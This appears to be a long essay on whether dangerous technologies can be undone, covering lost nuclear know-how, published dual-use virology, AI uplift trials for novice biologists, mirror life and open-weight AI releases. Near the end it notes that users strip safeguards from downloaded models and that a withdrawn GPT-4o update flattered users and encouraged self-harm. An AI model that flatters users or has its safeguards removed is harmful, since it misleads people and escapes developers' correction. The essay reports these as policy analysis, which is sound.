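Later programmes could buy equipment that earlier ones had to build. Iraq bought a great deal of it from Western companies, collected the published literature and obtained relevant computer programs. But it still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended its efforts in 1991, although it had been working on one since the mid-1970s. One assessment blamed a lack of skilled staff, though Israel had also forced Iraq to use a harder method of producing nuclear material by bombing its reactor in 1981. American officials said that China had given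 Pakistan the complete design of a tested Chinese weapon. Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it.

When Livermore opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, which deliberately tried a new kind of design, still failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, treats this as a striking case of missing tacit knowledge, but because the design was new, the failures are better evidence of how hard it is to invent a weapon than of how hard it is to copy one.

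MacKenzie and Spinardi reported some historical evidence against their own argument. Every programme outside the United States seems to have succeeded at its first test, which would be surprising if bomb-making depended heavily on skills that only earlier builders had. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic bombs to the more powerful hydrogen bomb, three did so faster than the Americans. The dates in the table also include the time spent producing uranium or plutonium, usually the largest and most expensive part of the work. Nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken, so they declined to estimate it.

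### How far the argument goes

According to the article's summary, nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". One qualification is that people would still know a bomb was possible. This knowledge has already affected history. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build a bomb until Britain tested one in 1952, and the French government committed itself to a weapons programme two years later. Related skills would also survive, because nuclear power stations employ people who can handle nuclear materials and makers of conventional weapons employ explosives experts.

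A government or terrorist group might, however, settle for a crude device. The well-documented programmes since 1945 all treated their first bomb as a step towards a better arsenal, so they did more work than a single crude weapon would need. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned that a small group could build such a weapon if it got hold of the nuclear material. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious assessment, in which he still considered it possible but put more weight on the range of skills required. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nobody could rule it out. If a crude bomb needs little tacit knowledge, a long gap would protect the world from large modern arsenals much better than from a single bomb.

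The figure of two generations is also a guess, though a reasonable one, because that is roughly how long it would take for everyone who had worked on the weapons, and everyone they had taught, to retire or die. No country with nuclear weapons has yet stopped work on them for that long.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought some of this loss could happen by accident. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a permanent test ban would leave the laboratories maintaining weapons that fewer and fewer of their staff had ever seen tested.

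The United States stopped testing again in 1992, but its laboratories stayed open, and the loss of tacit knowledge may be smaller than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared. Dennis points out that the people who machine the materials and assemble the weapons have tacit knowledge of their own, as well as the designers. Such knowledge may also change with the work instead of vanishing. Laboratory staff who can no longer test weapons can learn other skills, such as checking old weapons for decay and comparing computer models with smaller experiments.

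Other technologies have changed in this way. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory once depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. Skills built into equipment are easier to pass on, which makes uninvention less likely. But skills change form in this way only where a laboratory has a budget and a reason to preserve them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also asked what would happen if the work stopped altogether and nobody was there to learn the new skills.

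### Three physicists and a library

About thirty years before MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, the Livermore laboratory tested whether published knowledge was enough to design a nuclear weapon. In 1964 it asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one using only unclassified sources, as an "Nth country" might. American analysts in the 1960s used that phrase for whichever country might be next to get the bomb. Robert Selden joined the two physicists in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has released as much of the experiment's records as the government allows.

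The organisers took care to keep tacit knowledge out of the experiment. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have revealed that they were on the wrong track. They finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then spent months briefing officials around the country, and learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima. In a State Department memorandum, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton warned that the result had serious implications for arms control.

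The experiment is strong evidence that a simple bomb can be designed without help from experienced designers. It also supports the suspicion that the interviews with designers of advanced weapons gave an exaggerated picture of how much judgement a first bomb needs. However, James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, said the three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible, and had twenty years of published research that the wartime scientists lacked.

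The bomb existed only on paper. Nobody produced plutonium, machined a part or set off an explosion, and experts judged from the design that it would work. The project assumed that the imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a testing site. The report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost $60 million, in the prices of the time, and need several hundred staff. The experiment left out this practical work, which had caused most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes. Frank told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on real understanding was much harder.

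### Fogbank

The clearest example of lost nuclear knowledge comes from a working weapons programme. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the plant. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads, it needed more of the material.

The agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration, found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who understood production had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, quoted in Fox News's *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*. The report put the cost of dealing with the production problems at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was delayed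 until September 2008.

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", published by Los Alamos in 2009, reports that the new process followed the old one closely but used purer ingredients, and that the original product had depended on an impurity. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s did not know this and had not needed to, so they could not have recorded it. Better record-keeping would not have been enough, because the laboratory still had to discover that the impurity mattered.

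Some commentators saw the affair as proof that the weapons laboratories were losing their expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours reducing nuclear arsenals, replied that the auditors had found bad management rather than a lack of ability. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* likewise concluded that the government had only needed to give the work some priority. The NNSA blamed both the retirements and the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex production line, and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old, in a statement reproduced by the Center.

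These explanations are compatible, because the knowledge had been lost and a rich agency recovered it once it made the effort. Recovery took longer than the year's delay suggests, since the NNSA had already listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. But Fogbank was one material, missing for less than twenty years, in a country that still had weapons laboratories, finished warheads to examine and a large budget. A country that had abandoned nuclear weapons for two generations might find many such gaps at once, with none of those advantages.

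### Taking a weapons complex apart

If tacit knowledge depends on working laboratories and factories, then disarmament has to involve more than removing warheads. The complex that Ritchie wants unmade consists of materials, such as factories and uranium; competencies, or what people know how to do; institutions that fund and organise the work; and meanings, the reasons people give for having the weapons, such as safety or national prestige. The complex takes constant effort to maintain, and it starts to disintegrate when the links between these parts break.

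How easily a country could rebuild its nuclear weapons depends on how far its weapons programme has declined. In what Ritchie, following another scholar, calls weak decline, the country stops making the weapons but keeps everything it would need to start again. In strong decline, the factories are gone, the experts have retired and the remaining parts of the programme no longer work together. Rebuilding is then still possible, but very difficult.

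Ritchie therefore describes irreversibility as a spectrum. He takes the idea from a 2011 study by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, which ranked forms of disarmament by how hard and expensive it would be to rearm. At the easy end, a country takes its warheads apart but keeps the components. At the other end, it gives up all its weapons and every means of producing them. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons lies towards that end, because it requires countries to eliminate their weapons programmes or convert them irreversibly to other uses. Ritchie extends the spectrum to countries that also close their nuclear power stations, which would make rearmament harder still, although most governments regard civil nuclear power as their right.

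No point on the spectrum makes rearmament impossible. Ritchie accepts that a state willing to do whatever it takes and wait as long as necessary could probably build the bomb again. He borrows a distinction between total irreversibility, which is a permanent guarantee that nobody can give, and adequate irreversibility, which means making rearmament hard enough for the purpose at hand. People who say the bomb cannot be disinvented are demanding the total kind. Governments accept less in other agreements, since no treaty guarantees that its members will never break it. But "adequate" has no fixed measure, and two rivals who distrust each other may never agree on how many years of delay would be enough.

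Part of the difficulty of rebuilding nuclear weapons would be people's attitudes. Ritchie points out that Britain would find it very hard to make slavery acceptable again, even though nothing physical prevents it. If people came to find nuclear weapons similarly repugnant, a government would have to overcome that revulsion before it could start rebuilding them. The comparison is imperfect, because bringing back slavery would not give a country power over its neighbours, while a frightened government might think the bomb would save it.

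Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers and the laboratories lost experienced staff. Critics complained of "structural disarmament". The system was beginning to break down, although nobody had decided to disarm. The government then reversed the decline. So a weapons complex can decay through neglect, but a state that still wants the weapons can stop the decay if it notices in time. Ritchie calls the analysis speculative, because no long-established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

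### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. The government took them apart, destroyed the technical drawings and revealed the programme to the public only in 1993.

South Africa went a long way along Ritchie's spectrum but stopped well short of the far end. The weapons and the organisation that made them are gone, but the country kept many of the people involved, its nuclear power industry, and its store of highly enriched uranium, which international inspectors monitor. Carrigan describes how South Africa had built up its expertise by sending scientists to Western laboratories to train in peaceful nuclear work, including five laboratory heads who trained at Argonne in the United States. South Africa could try to turn civil expertise into a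 weapon again. It would probably need much less time than a country with no nuclear industry, because it already has highly enriched uranium, and producing that was the slowest part of most programmes. It would need more time than it would have in 1993, because the people who built the bombs have been retiring since then.

South Africa's disarmament has lasted mainly because its governments have not wanted the bomb back. Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, points out that the country disarmed as white minority rule was ending and the communist threat that had worried its leaders was disappearing. In Ritchie's terms, the meanings changed along with the materials. The case is a limited guide to other countries because South Africa's arsenal was small and secret, so few people's careers or beliefs depended on it, and no nuclear-armed rival stood to gain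 from its decision. The United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads and a nuclear-armed rival.

### Abandoned, or only put away?

In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, Ward Wilson argues that the debate about disinvention rests on a mistake. He agrees that nobody can disinvent the bomb, but says that no technology has ever been disinvented. People abandon technologies when they find them dangerous, useless or inferior to something else. His example is the hand mortar, a seventeenth-century gun that fired a grenade with a burning fuse and could easily blow up the soldier holding it. Armies stopped using it without any treaty, even though anyone who wanted one could still have made it. Wilson argues that if people decided nuclear weapons were equally clumsy and dangerous, they would abandon them too, and the surviving knowledge would not matter.

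This is logically right, but Wilson has shifted the disagreement to whether nuclear weapons are useful, which is harder to settle. Soldiers could see a hand mortar fail, but governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attack, and when no attack comes, nobody can be sure whether the weapons were the reason. Nuclear weapons might also be more useful to a country that had the only ones, whereas an army that had the only hand mortars would have gained very little.

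Wilson answers that a country that cheated could not conquer the world. He cites estimates that it could build at most 100 weapons in secret, and he expects the other former nuclear powers to rebuild their own within about six months, perhaps within 90 days. They could do this only if they had kept most of what they need to rebuild. Wilson is therefore relying on a small decline in the ability to make weapons to keep the peace, while MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that a large decline would.

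Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, prefers disarmament that countries can reverse. He calls irreversibility a fiction, because anyone who built the bomb once could build it again, and more easily the second time. He also doubts that irreversibility would be desirable, because a country unable to rearm would be helpless against a later threat to its existence that only nuclear weapons could deter. After the Cold War, the United States kept some of its retired warheads in storage in case relations with Russia worsened. Ford thinks that without these warheads, the United States would have cut its deployed forces more slowly. He also suspects that the shrinking of American weapons factories since then has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals, but he gives no evidence of their reasons.

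Some supporters of disarmament have also wanted to keep rearmament possible. Schell proposed that the former nuclear powers should deter one another by staying ready to rebuild. Ford doubts that this would work. In a 2010 passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he gave as a reason experts' doubts that a workforce with no experience of nuclear weapons could quickly and reliably reproduce current American designs. This seems to conflict with his later claim that rebuilding would be easier, but both statements can be true if they refer to different weapons. Having built nuclear weapons before makes a first, simple bomb easier to build, but it helps much less with a modern missile warhead once the people who made it have gone.

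Estimates of the time needed to rebuild therefore run from 90 days to many years, depending mostly on what a country has kept. Governments cannot remove the physics of the bomb from the textbooks, but they can slow rebuilding by closing factories, putting nuclear material under guard and letting skills lapse. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a determined programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. If rebuilding took five years instead of three months, other countries would also have a much better chance of discovering it and responding before there was a bomb. American intelligence followed South Africa's programme in reasonable detail, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, even though it was small and secret.

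## What happened after dangerous biology was published?

Governments can slow a nuclear weapons programme by guarding uranium and plutonium. For most of the twentieth century they could guard a dangerous virus in much the same way, by controlling the samples. That changed when biologists learned to read a virus's genetic sequence and then build a working virus from it, as a team in New York State did with poliovirus in 2002. Once a journal has published the sequence and the method, locking up the samples gives much less protection than it used to.

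Scientists and governments have argued over three publications in particular. Journals printed all three, and no one can withdraw the work now.

### The influenza of 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed an estimated 50 million people. Nobody at the time could isolate and preserve the virus, but tissue from a few victims survived. By 2005, American researchers had pieced together the full gene sequence. A team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the sequence to make live virus and study why the disease had been so deadly. *Nature* and *Science* published the work in October 2005.

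The US government first showed the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of experts it had set up that summer. According to NTI, an American organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats, some scientists thought it irresponsible to bring back a deadly extinct virus. The board nevertheless endorsed publication unanimously.

Anthony Fauci, head of the government's infectious disease institute, and Julie Gerberding, head of the CDC, set out the official case for publication in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005). They wrote that the techniques were already available to anyone with the will and the means to use them, and that a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce. They also expected the 1918 sequence to immediately help scientists recognise changes that might let H5N1, a bird flu, spread between humans.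 H5N1 had infected at least 116 people in Asia since December 2003 and killed 60 of them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy replied in the *New York Times* that the government had published the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They considered this worse than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because the weapon could be made without plutonium.

In 2005, Fauci and Gerberding weighed "certain benefits" against "theoretical risks", but both were forecasts at the time. In the twenty-one years since, nobody has publicly traced any harm to the papers. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out future harm, because the papers will still be available when the equipment is cheaper and more people know how to use it. The world was also somewhat lucky with this virus, which would probably kill a much smaller share of people today than it did in 1918, because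 most have been exposed to its descendants that still circulate as seasonal flu.

### The bird flu papers

The next dispute was about H5N1 flu, to which hardly anyone was immune. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced flu viruses that carried H5N1 genes and spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Wild H5N1 seldom spreads between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

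In December 2011 the NSABB asked the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It was worried about both terrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference in Malta, so people knew it was possible before the board tried to protect the method.

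Publishing the papers with some details removed was very hard to arrange. Health laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to want those details. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to cut the papers, but only if the US government found a way to get the full versions to people who needed them. The government never found one, as export controls and freedom-of-information law both made it difficult, and officials would have had to decide which scientists in which countries to trust, knowing that any of them could pass the details on. In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, attended by many influenza researchers, recommended publishing both papers in full.

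The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. Its members backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they now thought the papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm, and they had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also made it clearer that ferrets did not die when they caught the altered virus through the air. The journals published both papers within three months.

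Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, objected to how it had reached this decision. He complained in a letter that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication (Richards, *Flu Review Criticized*).

In January 2012, 39 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in their experiments, which they later extended until January 2013. The pause held because few laboratories could do the work and their leaders had signed the announcement. It delayed new results but could not undo those already in the manuscripts.

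Governments concluded that they needed to step in earlier. New American policies made funding agencies and research institutions responsible for reviewing projects regularly so that they could catch risky ones before anyone had written a manuscript, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. In 2014 the US government went further and suspended funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in 2017.

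### Horsepox

These rules did not cover a Canadian laboratory funded by a private company. In 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told the WHO's smallpox research committee that his laboratory had made horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct in nature. According to Berger (2024), the work took six months and cost about $100,000. The committee's experts had no chance to advise against the project, because they heard of it only after it was finished (Michigan Public, 2018).

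Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that a method for making horsepox would help somebody make smallpox. The worry was only about the information, whereas work on the 1918 virus and H5N1 also carried the risk of a dangerous virus escaping from the laboratory.

*PLOS ONE* published the method in January 2018, after its publisher asked a committee of editors and outside experts to review the paper and they unanimously agreed to print it. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) quotes their reasons. They found nothing new that specifically enabled anyone to make smallpox, since other scientists had already used similar methods on influenza and polio, and they thought the work might lead to better vaccines. Evans also told CIDRAP News, in *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes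 dual-use controversy*, that the paper described nothing the field did not already know well.

Critics disputed both reasons. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox, said the paper described things he would not have known how to do. Others asked why the world needed another smallpox vaccine when it already had several. The company stood to profit from one, because the American government offers financial rewards for developing such products.

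There is also a tension in the defence of the paper. One of the researchers' stated aims was to show that someone could synthesise a virus of this family, and Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, concluded that probably no virus is now out of reach. If that was news, the work gave would-be imitators valuable information, even if every technique in it was familiar. But they had that information as soon as the result became public, well before the paper came out. The paper added a worked example, which saves a competent reader time. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many scientists decides for all of them.

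### What is left of smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two were authorised to hold the virus: the CDC's in Atlanta and a Russian one, now at Koltsovo in Siberia.

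The plan was to destroy those samples too. In 1990 American officials proposed that scientists first record the virus's genetic sequence, so that researchers could keep studying it after the virus was gone. Scientists completed and published the first sequences within a few years. Keeping the sequence seemed safe at the time, because nobody knew how to turn one that long back into a virus.

In 1996 the WHO's member states agreed to destroy the remaining smallpox stocks by June 1999, but they have put it off ever since. The United States and Russia wanted live virus for testing drugs and vaccines, in case another country or a terrorist group had kept some. Supporters of destruction pointed to the danger of accidents. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The count of samples was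 never certain either. In 2014 staff clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and two still contained live virus.

Advances in making DNA changed this argument before the horsepox paper appeared. In 2015 a group advising the WHO concluded that nobody could eliminate the risk of smallpox returning, because people would always be able to recreate the virus. Supporters of destruction then argued that there was no reason to keep the virus, since scientists could rebuild it if they ever truly needed it. Opponents argued that an attacker could rebuild it too, which made drugs and vaccines more necessary and destruction less useful.

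On both arguments, the published sequence amounts to a stock of the virus that nobody can destroy. Destroying the vials would still be worthwhile, because nobody could then steal or spill their contents. But it would no longer complete the eradication of smallpox as the planners of 1990 understood it. How long the disease stays away depends partly on how hard it is to make the virus from the sequence.

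### Why the recipe may not be enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) both argue that making a weapon from published biology is harder than the publication disputes suggest. Both scholars interviewed former weapons scientists, and their argument is much like the one MacKenzie and Spinardi made about bombs. Living material varies from batch to batch and reacts to small differences in handling, so a written procedure that works in one laboratory often fails in another.

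Their best evidence is from the Soviet Union, which had the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In the 1980s it moved production of an anthrax weapon from Sverdlovsk, in Russia, to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Although the new plant had the written procedures, and specialists who knew the work moved there to help, it still needed several years to produce the weapon. Secrecy made such problems worse, because the programme kept its institutes apart and scientists could not freely ask one another what had gone wrong.

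Vogel also investigated the 2002 poliovirus experiment, which had caused alarm because the team worked from a published sequence. One step required a delicate preparation that even experienced people in that laboratory sometimes failed to make. A stranger working only from the paper would have faced the same difficulty as Collins's laser-builders.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried biological weapons first. It had money, buildings and members with scientific degrees, but its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to a lack of practical experience and to secrecy and fear within the cult, which kept members from learning from their mistakes. But the anthrax the cult sprayed came from a harmless vaccine strain. At least that mistake was due to a lack of information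 rather than practical skill, so it is poor evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge.

The need for tacit knowledge stops only people who cannot acquire it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist with decades of experience at an army laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion, but an expert with that experience would not have needed a journal to explain the work. The number of people with relevant skills also grows as universities train them and companies sell machines and services that replace difficult handwork.

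So publication matters most to people who have enough skill to use a paper but not enough to do the work without it. There are more of them each year, and AI might now let people with no laboratory skill use these papers too.

### Does AI supply the missing skill?

A chatbot might help a beginner as an experienced colleague would, by answering questions and suggesting why an experiment failed. Unlike a colleague, it can do this at any hour and for thousands of people at once.

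Virologists have tested whether models know enough to do this. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Specialists find these questions hard to answer by searching the internet. The test's creators reported in 2025 that the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions matched to each expert's specialism. Newer models continue to do well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places its model among the best on the test's 107 questions that do not require an image.

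Some models that anyone can download have this kind of knowledge too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's open-weight models all scored above the human average of 40 per cent on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. But when asked to repair faulty laboratory procedures, they all scored below 42 per cent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

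These results make the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge less clear. If a virologist can put a piece of know-how into a question and a marking scheme, it has become explicit, even if no textbook contains it. Anyone can then get it from a model that has learned it. Unless developers filter such material out of the training data, advice that used to be lost when an expert retired could last as long as any copy of the model. But a test of this kind doesn't measure manual skill, or whether a beginner would know what to ask.

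*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners solve difficult biology problems on a computer. The 57 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models of 2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

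The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. More troubling, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. About 90 per cent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble, though none of them did any laboratory work in the study.

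Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the experiment in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its sequence. The virus was harmless. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

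The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Before the trial, both the researchers and a group of experts and experienced forecasters had assumed that AI would roughly double the success rate.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks: researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
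| Three central tasks: outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three central tasks: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the central tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not measure AI's effect precisely. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

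There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial only partly supports the idea that tacit knowledge still protects us. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which makes sense if people learn handwork best by watching someone do it. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, the task that the researchers had expected to depend most on skills passed from person to person. Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because the models recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Those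 are failures of explicit knowledge, which better models are likely to correct. The models in the trial were already more than a year behind the best ones by late 2026.

Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and tested them separately. But they gave participants only eight weeks and a few hours of training in using AI, while a determined person could spend years. Their results are good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not make beginners into competent virologists in that time. They are much weaker evidence about today's models. They also don't cover people who already have some training, who may be better at spotting a wrong answer and asking the right follow-up question.

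If AI does weaken the barrier, more people will be able to use methods that journals have already published. An editor who published a method in 2005 or 2018 could reasonably assume that few readers had the skill to use it. That assumption is now in doubt, but no one can undo the publication.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, before there was anything to publish, 38 scientists asked the world not to create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. No such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

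Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment without natural predators. They argued that nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed the danger was not extraordinary. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

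As far as anyone can tell, the world would lose little by giving up mirror life. Researchers want mirror molecules for medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but they can make these chemically, without creating anything alive. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in the organisms themselves and estimates that they are at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) suggests ten to thirty years.

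Many organisations have since endorsed the warning, but none has made it binding. Think Global Health reports that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. An American and a Chinese arms control organisation have jointly declared that no one should ever create such organisms, and the British government has promised to work on the risk, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, is drafting recommendations for governments. But Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could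 be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, is disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium.

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because once a mirror organism exists, the knowledge of how to make and modify it could spread too fast to contain. The organism could also copy itself.

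Getting every capable laboratory to refrain from creating mirror life should be easier than getting every copy of a published file erased. Many people may hold the file, and any of them can defy a recall by doing nothing. No laboratory can yet make a mirror bacterium, and the first ones able to try will probably be few and well funded. A team that went ahead anyway would need years of work, during which others might notice and object, and it would have to start without proof that the goal was possible. Laboratories that abstain can also change their minds later if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, whereas the release of a mirror organism could not be undone.

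These advantages will shrink as the chemistry improves. The UN's advisers, quoted by BBC Science Focus, expect continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, increasing the number of people who might attempt it. Much of that progress will come from legitimate work on medicines. Some scientists therefore want to stop well short of a living cell, at the mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins. Stopping that early would rule out some useful research, but a later limit would leave less work for anyone who decided to ignore it.

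## Can a released AI model be recalled?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted laboratories to decide before there was anything to release. AI developers make a similar decision whenever they finish training a model. They can later reverse a decision to keep its weights on their own computers, but not a decision to let the public download them.

### What a developer can do with a closed model

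A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls or authorises, and people use it by sending requests over the internet. The developer can therefore monitor use for signs of misuse and check who its customers are. It can retrain the model or add filters that block dangerous requests, and every customer gets the new version at once. It can also close accounts, offer a version only to approved organisations, or withdraw the model altogether.

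OpenAI used some of these powers in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version. Outside testers had found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

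People who download the weights run the model on computers they choose, so the developer no longer sees their requests. Any filters that came with the model are separate programs that users can leave switched off. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to avoid, but users can remove those too by training the model further. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models to remove their safeguards.

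| Power | Closed model | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer can inspect requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Patch | Every user gets the fix | Users choose whether to install the fix |
| Restrict | The developer can refuse or remove customers | The developer can only enforce a licence |
| Withdraw | Access ends for everyone | New downloads may stop, but existing copies still work |

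The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the release of a model's weights as irreversible, since there is no way to roll back all the existing copies (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A developer can delay this step by releasing a model in stages, first through its own service and only later as a download. This gives the developer time to find faults while it can still correct them for everyone.

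### Earlier attempts to control weights

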